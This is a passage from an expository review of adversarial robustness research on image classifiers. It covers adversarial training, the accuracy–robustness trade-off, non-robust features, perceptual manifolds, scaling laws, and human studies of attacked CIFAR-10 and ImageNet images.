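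Changing the attack's objective lowers accuracy more than adding steps does. One network that Qin and colleagues trained with PGD had 56.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, 54.0% under a stronger untargeted attack and 48.8% under MultiTargeted. Not every attack is equally effective, even when the loss is nearly linear, because cross-entropy misses some errors.

Qin and colleagues also trained networks to have a small γ by adding it to the loss, together with a penalty on the predicted change δ · ∇L. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell 3.1 points between the 20-step attack and MultiTargeted, from 54.2% to 51.1%, compared with 8 points for PGD training. On ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255, a network trained with two steps per update reached 47.0% accuracy on 1,000 attacked images after 7 hours of training. Training with 30-step PGD took 36 hours and reached 39.7%. Making the loss more linear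 slightly improved robustness and made the weak attacks more accurate, which is evidence that the better PGD result did not depend on a distorted loss.

### Flatter or more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the image. They proposed penalising curvature directly and reported robustness similar to that of adversarial training. In Qin and colleagues' tests, however, their own version of the curvature penalty reached 45.4% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack, compared with 48.8% for PGD training with the same architecture.

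A more recent measurement complicates the description of these networks as "more linear". In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into features before the final layer. They moved each image in random directions and recorded how far it could move before the features differed from the gradient's prediction by more than 10%. For an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, this distance was a typical pixel change of about 0.2 on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial training left it almost unchanged, at 0.20 to 0.23, across networks trained with ℓ2 limits from 0.03 to 5.

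Adversarial training reduced the mean squared length of the predicted response by a factor of about 1,700, which makes the predicted movement of the features roughly 40 times shorter. It made the features much less sensitive near the image but did not extend the range over which the linear prediction holds.

The two results are compatible because γ is an absolute error, while Szymkowiak and colleagues measured a relative one. Suppose one network's response to a change of size t is 10t + 50t² and another's is 0.1t + 0.5t². Both differ from their linear predictions by 10% at t = 0.02. At t = 1, the first network's prediction is wrong by 50 and the second's by only 0.5. The guarantee for FGSM depends on the absolute error, so flattening the loss is enough to make a simple attack reliable.

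In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the surface where a CIFAR-10 network's answer changes. Adversarial training flattened this surface more in the directions where it came closest to the image than in random directions. By using random directions, Szymkowiak and colleagues may therefore have missed part of the effect that benefits an attacker.

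Too little curvature can also reduce robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) varied the curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear function applied in each unit of a network. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, for three training methods and two network sizes. For the ordinary softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which Qin and colleagues used, that maximum is only 0.25. Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to a trade-off in which too little curvature limits what the network can represent and too much makes the loss change sharply with the weights. Sharpness in the weights relates to how well training carries over to new images, so this result is weak evidence about the attacker's search. They trained each configuration only once.

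### How many directions lead to an error

Paiton and colleagues also counted the directions in which a small change to an image causes an error. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both, and so on. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

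For the ordinary network, a change of length 0.5 was enough to cause an error on all 100 images, even in the tenth direction. For the adversarially trained network, the reported figures imply errors on 28 images in the first direction, seven in the second and four in the tenth. At twice the limit, errors rise to 60 in the first direction and 40 in the second.

Adversarial training removes most of the directions in which a small perturbation causes an error, but it often leaves one. This helps explain why random noise is harmless while a gradient attack still works, because the attack needs to find only that one direction. The search used to count these directions is approximate and may miss smaller perturbations that cause errors, so the true counts could be higher.

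The remaining errors also involve a wider variety of wrong classes. For eight of the ten classes, the nearby wrong answers were spread more evenly across the other classes after adversarial training than before. This may partly explain why attacks that target each wrong class in turn find errors that an untargeted attack misses.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

The remaining errors may come from a shortage of training data, or they may occur because accuracy on clean images and robustness require different classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that the second explanation can hold, using a task that Tramèr and Boneh later adapted to show the conflict between norms. Both versions of the task have a strong feature, which matches the label y with probability p, and d weak features, whose means are ηy.

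Let p = 0.95, d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054. The sign of the sum of the weak features then predicts the class correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. As in Tramèr and Boneh's version, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 2η, here about 0.108, can make the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class but cannot flip the strong feature.

The attack reverses which clue a classifier should trust:

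| Strong and weak features | Share of clean inputs | Right answer on clean inputs | Share of attacked inputs | Right answer on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to the same class | 95% | That class | 5% | The other class |
| Point to different classes | 5% | The weak features' class | 95% | The strong feature's class |

A classifier cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones in the second row. If it follows the weak features, it gets the rare clean cases right and the common attacked cases wrong. Following the strong feature gives 95% accuracy both with and without an attack. To exceed 95% on clean inputs, the classifier has to follow the weak features in some cases, which lowers its accuracy under attack. Its robust accuracy can be at most p/(1 − p) = 19 times its clean error, so a classifier with 1% clean error has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data does not help,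 because the proof covers every possible classifier.

The proof works because the attacker can make one class look exactly like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that attackers cannot do this on standard image datasets. They found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212, or 54/255, in some colour value. Changing both images by 8/255 can close at most 16/255 of that gap.

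A classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest known image in the ℓ∞ norm would be both robust and accurate on such data. An attack of size 8/255 leaves a training image within 8/255 of its original and at least 46/255 from every image of another class, so the predicted class cannot change. Yang and colleagues concluded that the observed conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods, which either fail to make the network's output change slowly enough or fail to carry that property over to new images.

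This shows that a suitable classifier exists for the images in the dataset, but not how to learn one that works on others. The nearest image in pixel values is often a poor guide to what a new photograph shows. Separation between 50,000 sampled images also does not prove that all possible photographs are as far apart. Still, the reply weakens the claim that the conflict is unavoidable at 8/255. Results on CIFAR-10 support the reply, since better training data raised clean and robust accuracy together.

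*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* traces part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the network's last layer, which usually scores each class by multiplying the features h by that class's weights w. The paper argues that these scores respond more strongly to changes in the features than distances to class centres do, which helps the layer separate similar classes but also helps an attacker. However, a large relative change in the scores need not change which class scores highest. Expanding ‖h − w‖² shows that the class with the nearest centre w also has the highest value of h·w − ‖w‖²/2. Choosing the nearest centre therefore produces flat boundaries in the feature space, as the usual layer does, and is not inherently harder to fool.

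### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a related account that applies to real photographs. They defined a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that its sign tends to match the label's. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Non-robust features are useful but not robustly useful. They help a network classify clean images, but an attacker can reverse them with changes that people do not notice.

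The main evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Attack the image within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 until an ordinary network calls it a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
4. Do the same for the rest of the training set and train a new network on the result.
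5. Test the new network on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabeled to a person, but a network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random. The attack had evidently added patterns that also distinguish real cats from other animals.

With random labels, the network might still have learned from features that people recognise, because the attack may have strengthened them slightly. Ilyas and colleagues largely ruled this out by always changing each class's label to the next one on a fixed list. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to mislabel dogs, and would do worse than guessing on the test images. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones.

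This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, an effect Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013. Two networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features, and an attacker who reverses those features fools both.

The experiment shows that some adversarial changes contain useful patterns, but not that all of them do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fooled their target network but not others. A network trained on these examples with the attacker's labels learned almost nothing about the real classes, so the errors appear to be accidents of the target network's training.

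The non-robust features account also explains ordinary networks more completely than the best defended ones. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on features that an attacker can reverse. If this worked perfectly on new images, the network would lose some clean accuracy because it had given up useful information, but attacks would cause no further errors. The best CIFAR-10 network classifies about 94% of clean images correctly and about 74% under attack, so it still relies on features that an attacker can reverse on new images. The account describes what the attacker exploits, but does not explain why training failed to remove it.

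### Concentration of measure

Some researchers have argued that errors near most images result from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The networks made no errors on millions of random points, but gradient attacks still found points on the spheres that the networks misclassified.

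In many dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. A region that covers only a small share of the surface can therefore be close to nearly every point. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

z / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the distance is at most about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the bound to only about 0.21. Two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Networks of several designs came close to the bound, so they arranged their few errors about as well as geometry allows.

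The only way to eliminate adversarial examples completely in this task is to make no errors, which a simple rule based on distance from the centre achieves. The theorem also assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere, which is not true of photographs.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) replaced the spheres with the cube of all possible images in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They allow the data to be uneven, but the result depends on how uneven they are. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, compared with an even spread. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube, the share of its images that are safe from an ℓ2 change of length ε is at most

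U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 0.5, at most about 15% of the images can be safe. If the images of a class fill only a thousandth of the cube, U is at least 1,000 and the formula gives an upper limit of 145 on the safe share. A share can never exceed 1, so the bound then places no limit on robustness. Photographs of dogs must fill far less than a thousandth of the cube, because random points in it look like coloured noise.

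Measured accuracy confirms that an even spread of images is the wrong model for photographs. The WideResNet from Zekai Wang's group had 69.8% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, despite being trained for a different norm. The argument is even weaker for the usual ℓ∞ limit. If images did fill the cube evenly, a classifier could split them by whether one chosen colour value is above or below 0.5. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 could then change the answer for only about 6% of images, whatever the number of dimensions.

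Shafahi and colleagues recognised that the number of pixels does not determine robustness by itself. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels, which gives 3,136 numbers per image, about as many as in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Networks for the enlarged digits were much harder to fool than networks for CIFAR-10. The complexity of the images seems to matter more than their size, but the theorem does not specify how much robustness is possible at a given complexity.

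### Perceptual manifolds

A recent account shifts attention from the space of images to the region that a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images to which it gives that class with high confidence:

{ x with every value between 0 and 1, such that p(c | x) > 0.9 }

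The set of images that a network classifies as "cat" includes pictures of cats, but also an enormous number of images that look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of something else will be close to it, so a small change will be enough to make the network classify the photograph as a cat.

To sample the set, they start from an image of random pixel values and follow the gradient that raises log p(c | x), clipping the pixels to the valid range after every step. They stop when p(c | x) passes 0.9, then estimate the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways.

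The participation ratio uses the variance of the samples along each of their principal directions, λ₁ to λ_D:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The ratio measures how many directions contribute substantially to the spread. It is 100 if 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, but only 1.2 if one of those 100 directions has 90% of the variance and the other 99 share the remainder.

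The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension of data from the distances between samples. For each image, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds m with probability m^−d, so the median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only about 1.035 in 20. The method underestimates high dimensions unless there are an enormous number of samples, so its larger estimates are lower bounds.

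CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, the most that either estimate could reach in principle. The main results were as follows:

| Collection of images | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary WideResNet, 0% robust accuracy | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The ordinary network's set spreads in nearly every direction, and even the most robust networks' sets spread in far more directions than the photographs do. The same contrast appears on larger images, where an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave similarly high values, and its results for a string of random letters and for "a photo of a bedroom"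 were indistinguishable.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and both estimates of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. They also predicted that lower-dimensional sets would lie further from a random image. The squared ℓ2 distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

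Most samples looked like noise, but the most robust networks produced some recognisable ones in a few classes. A network with 71.1% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and the sample sets for these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. The main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples still matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

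### What the correlation leaves unproved

The measured dimension depends heavily on how the researchers sampled the images. A network's probabilities vary continuously with the image, so any image inside the set can change slightly in any direction and stay in the set. Each set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense. The participation ratio instead describes how the sampled images spread out.

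Those samples begin as noise. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change is enough for it to classify the noise as a cat, and the sample remains almost pure noise. A million samples of uniform noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, because random sampling makes the variances slightly unequal, so the ordinary network's value of about 3,060 is nearly what the starting images would give without any network. With a robust network, the search must move further from the starting noise, which gives a pattern more opportunity to form. Part of the correlation between dimension and distance therefore comes from the method. Even so, noise lies strikingly close to every class of an ordinary network.

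The confidence threshold creates another difficulty, because the distance to the set can change while robustness stays the same. Robust networks typically give the correct class only 60% to 70% probability on photographs they classify correctly, so many real photographs fall outside the set. Doubling all of a network's logits would raise a probability of 65% to about 97% if the other nine classes shared the rest equally. This would bring many more images into the set without changing any of the network's predictions or its true robust accuracy.

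Salvatore and colleagues offer a simplified calculation to connect dimension with distance. They treat the set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, and find that the squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term falls from 510 at d = 10 to 2 at d = 3,060. In their simulation the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can move an image by a squared distance of at most 3, so the calculation gives the direction of the effect without predicting success at the usual limit. It also puts a set with 250 dimensions almost as far away as one with 10, at 470 against 510. On this model, closing the remaining gap between the most robust networks and real photographs would gain very little.

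Some networks fit the proposed explanation poorly. One of the 18, a network from Wong and colleagues with 43.2% robust accuracy, had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs. It therefore reached nearly half of the achievable robustness even though its sets were still close to full dimension for at least one class. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that robustness requires low-dimensional sets, but it is compatible with a weaker link at higher accuracies.

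The 18 networks also differ in training data, architecture and length of training. Training on more generated images, for example, could improve robustness and reduce the measured dimension without either change causing the other. None of the networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. A much stronger test of whether dimension affects robustness would be to lower it while holding the data and architecture fixed, then measure accuracy under attack.

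## The limits of scaling, and attacked images that people also misread (2020–2026)

A robustness test scores each attacked image against its original label, which is valid only if no change within the limit alters what the picture shows. If an attacker turns a 3 into a 5 within the limit, the test counts the correct answer "5" as an error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens often on MNIST. Later work examines how many of the errors on CIFAR-10 are of this kind, and whether larger networks and more data could remove the rest.

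### Changes that alter the true class

For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class. Norms only roughly match human perception, so some changes larger than ε* don't alter the class people see. A network that is robust only up to a limit below ε* may still misclassify images with these harmless changes. If the limit is above ε*, the network assigns the same class to every image within it, including some that people see as a different class, so it must misclassify some images.

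A better measure of distance would avoid this conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

To find class-changing perturbations on MNIST, they took a test digit and searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the test digit toward it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new class:

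| Limit | Automatic search | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An earlier defence came with a proof that its network gives the test label for at least 87% of digits under every change of up to 0.4. On the automatic alterations at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps giving the original label, even when people see a different digit. If people see a new digit in 88% of cases and the network's answer cannot change in 87%, both are true for at least 75% of digits.

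At a perturbation limit of 0.3, the one Mądry and colleagues used, the automatic search changed what people saw in 21 digits. An undefended network's labels matched people's on a third of these digits, and a PGD-trained network's matched on none. The sample is tiny, but networks trained at larger limits also matched people's labels less often.

Such networks can still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST contains only centred, cleaned-up digits, not altered ones. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the class 8 fairly well in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, although it does not define an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made networks' labels match people's more often, but still less often than an undefended network's.

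In 2020 no network was robust enough on photographs to show the same problem clearly. Tramèr and colleagues cited earlier findings that changes of 25/255 reliably fool people who label CIFAR-10 images, and that 16/255 can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 seemed safer, especially as training images from different classes always differ by at least 54/255 in some colour value. But people can see another class in an altered image even if it isn't close to any existing photograph.

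### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the network at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, wanted to know why the dataset remained unsolved. They first tested whether a lack of scale was to blame, by fitting a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by FID, which is zero for a perfect match with real images:

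B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. Better images lower E. They also raise B slightly, so training on more of them reduces the loss more.

To fit the formula, they first trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on five amounts of their best generated images, from 5 million to 100 million. They fitted the main constants to these 40 runs, leaving out those in which small networks had trained on far more data than they could use, though including them changed the constants little. They then held the main constants fixed and fitted the two quality exponents to runs on three sets of worse images. The formula accurately predicted the losses on two further sets that they had not used in the fit.

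The loss is the TRADES loss with a weight of 5, so it mixes clean and attacked performance. To convert it to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss, they fitted a straight line:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations. With this last relation, the formula also gives the best division of a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. The table applies the published constants to five cases. The cases with 10^25 and 10^30 operations use the best division:

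| Case | Weights | Training images | FID | Loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best network of 2024 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 0.70 | 73.7% |
| Unlimited scale, same image quality | – | – | 1.65 | 0.56 | 83.7% |
| 10^25 operations, perfect images | 10 billion | 126 billion | 0 | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| 10^30 operations, perfect images | 2.8 trillion | 45 trillion | 0 | 0.49 | 88.7% |
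| Unlimited scale, perfect images | – | – | 0 | 0.48 | 89.8% |

The best network took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations to train and has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about a point lower than under this PGD attack, so the formula fits the network well. It predicts that unlimited scale would add only ten points with training images of the same quality, and that perfect images would add another six, bringing accuracy to just under 90%.

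Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human performance is about 90% and that training a network to match it would take roughly 10^30 operations. That is about 700 million times the computation used to train the best network, and would take 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors some 3,000 years. They concluded that progress depends more on better training algorithms and architectures than on scale.

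### How far to trust the plateau

Within the range of the experiments, the formula implied that the previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, was 0.9 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack. Network size and training data should grow at nearly the same rate. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

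The plateau lies far outside that range. No one has trained on generated images with an FID of zero, and 10^30 operations is almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. The researchers also fitted a more complex formula that covers the worst images too. With it, the remaining loss for perfect images is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau from 89.8% to 86.8%. The plateau also depends on a straight line from loss to accuracy. That line gives 100% at a loss of 0.34 and more than 100% below that, so the true relationship must bend somewhere, perhaps before the loss falls to 0.48.

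All the networks used to derive the formula were WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' transformer later reached 75.0% under AutoAttack with a sixth as many distinct generated images, so changing the architecture can shift the curve.

A smaller study points to equally slow growth. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps. They grouped the networks into 19 bins by computation and fitted a curve to the best AutoAttack accuracy from each bin. Accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation would multiply accuracy by 1.023, for example from 60% to 61.4%.

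Extending that curve from 73.7% by a factor of 700 million gives about 90%, close to the other estimate. The agreement means little, because the exponent is rounded. Any value from 0.005 to 0.015 fits the published figure, and these give anything from 82% to 100%. The curve also has no plateau, so it cannot confirm one, and the two studies share an author. (A more recent scaling law, from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, does not apply here. It covers general-purpose networks without PGD training, tested on visible changes such as masks.)

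Estimated ceilings of robust accuracy can be badly wrong. Zhang and Sun derived one in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) from the Bayes error, the error that even an ideal classifier makes because some images could belong to more than one class. Requiring robustness increases this error, since no answer can be robust for an image within ε of an uncertain one. They calculated that no classifier can exceed 67.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of only 2/255.

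The best network has 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its true robust accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high as at 8/255. For the ceiling to hold, AutoAttack would have to miss errors on at least 6% of images, but combinations of 17 attacks on similar networks raised the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over AutoAttack alone. The problem is probably Zhang and Sun's estimate of how images of each class are distributed. They used kernel density estimation, which spreads a little probability around each known image and works poorly in 3,072 dimensions.

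### People judge the images that fooled the network

If some attacked images no longer show their original class, accuracy should plateau below 100%. To look for such images, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group labelled each attacked image with one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 did the same. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

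The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original class, or if one judge chose it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. For instance, one attacked image of a horse looks like a different animal. The other 61% show no clear object.

The 727 images are 28% of the network's errors. Removing them from the test changes the scores as follows:

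| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the test | 10,000 | 9,273 |
| Network, correct answers | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| Average person, correct answers (estimate) | 9,046 | 8,945 |
| Network, accuracy | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, accuracy (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises the accuracy of both the network and people by about six points and slightly widens the gap between them. People got only about 100 of the 727 invalid images right, little better than guessing, so removing these images discards few of their correct answers. On the 1,902 valid images that the network got wrong, people were right about 83% of the time. Invalid images therefore explain part of the shortfall from 100% accuracy, but almost none of the gap between the network and people.

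### Weaknesses of the human study

The study had only three judges, all colleagues from one research group who knew what it was about. The rule for validity could also make the count of 727 invalid images too low or too high. One confident person is enough to make an image valid, even if the attack misled everyone else. But validity doesn't depend on whether people recognised the clean version, so an image can count as invalid because the original photograph was unclear. Average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images and about 89% on the clean ones, so people misread about 300 of the 2,629 images even without an attack.

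The human estimate of 90.46% also assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the attack failed. Nobody tested people on those images, so the estimate is generous in this respect.

A larger problem is that AutoAttack designed every change to fool the network, not people. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 images correctly, which would give it 85.31% by the same calculation, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is more robust than the network, because the images weren't designed to fool GPT-4. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network scored 14 points higher on images made to fool a separately trained copy than on images made to fool the network itself. An attack aimed at people might remove much of their 17-point lead over the best network, but it would need a usable model of human vision.

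Bartoldson and colleagues treat the match between the predicted plateau and the human estimate, both 90%, as support for each figure. The support is weak because the alternative formula gives a plateau of about 87%, and the human errors include photographs that people misread without an attack. The number of invalid images could also change as networks improve, because attacks on more robust networks tend to produce changes that people can recognise. The weaker attacks used in training may also create invalid images. When the researchers ran ten steps of PGD on a test image of a horse, the result looked partly like a dog.

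### Larger images

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo give further evidence that attacks on robust networks can mislead people. They used PGD to alter 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs and recruited 119 people online. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

With an ℓ2 limit of 30, image changes computed using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, while those computed using a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 limit of 3 led people to choose a wrong category about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

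These changes are much larger than those in standard tests. An ImageNet picture of this size has 150,528 values, so moving every value by the usual 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6. A norm of 30 corresponds to moving every value by about 20/255. To make as many errors as a separately trained copy of the robust network, people needed changes about twice as large. Gaziv and colleagues show that people and robust networks share some weaknesses, but they do not show how many images in the ImageNet benchmark are invalid.

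Fort found a little evidence that people also misread images altered within the standard CIFAR limit of 8/255. He showed a lecture audience two such images from CIFAR-100, and most of the audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as his network did. However, he had picked the two images and offered only a few classes to choose from.

Robust networks can share errors with people and still classify images differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers, with ten people judging each picture. A person's choice matched the majority of the others who judged the same picture about 86% of the time. The two networks agreed with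 people 49% to 51% of the time, which is chance level.

That test is deliberately harsh on those networks, so the researchers also tested 17 other networks from RobustBench on the same pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks with higher accuracy under PGD agreed with people no more often than the others, which gives little reason to expect that higher scores on the current benchmark will bring networks closer to human judgement. The result does not affect the count of invalid images on CIFAR-10, because the pictures are not small changes to photographs.
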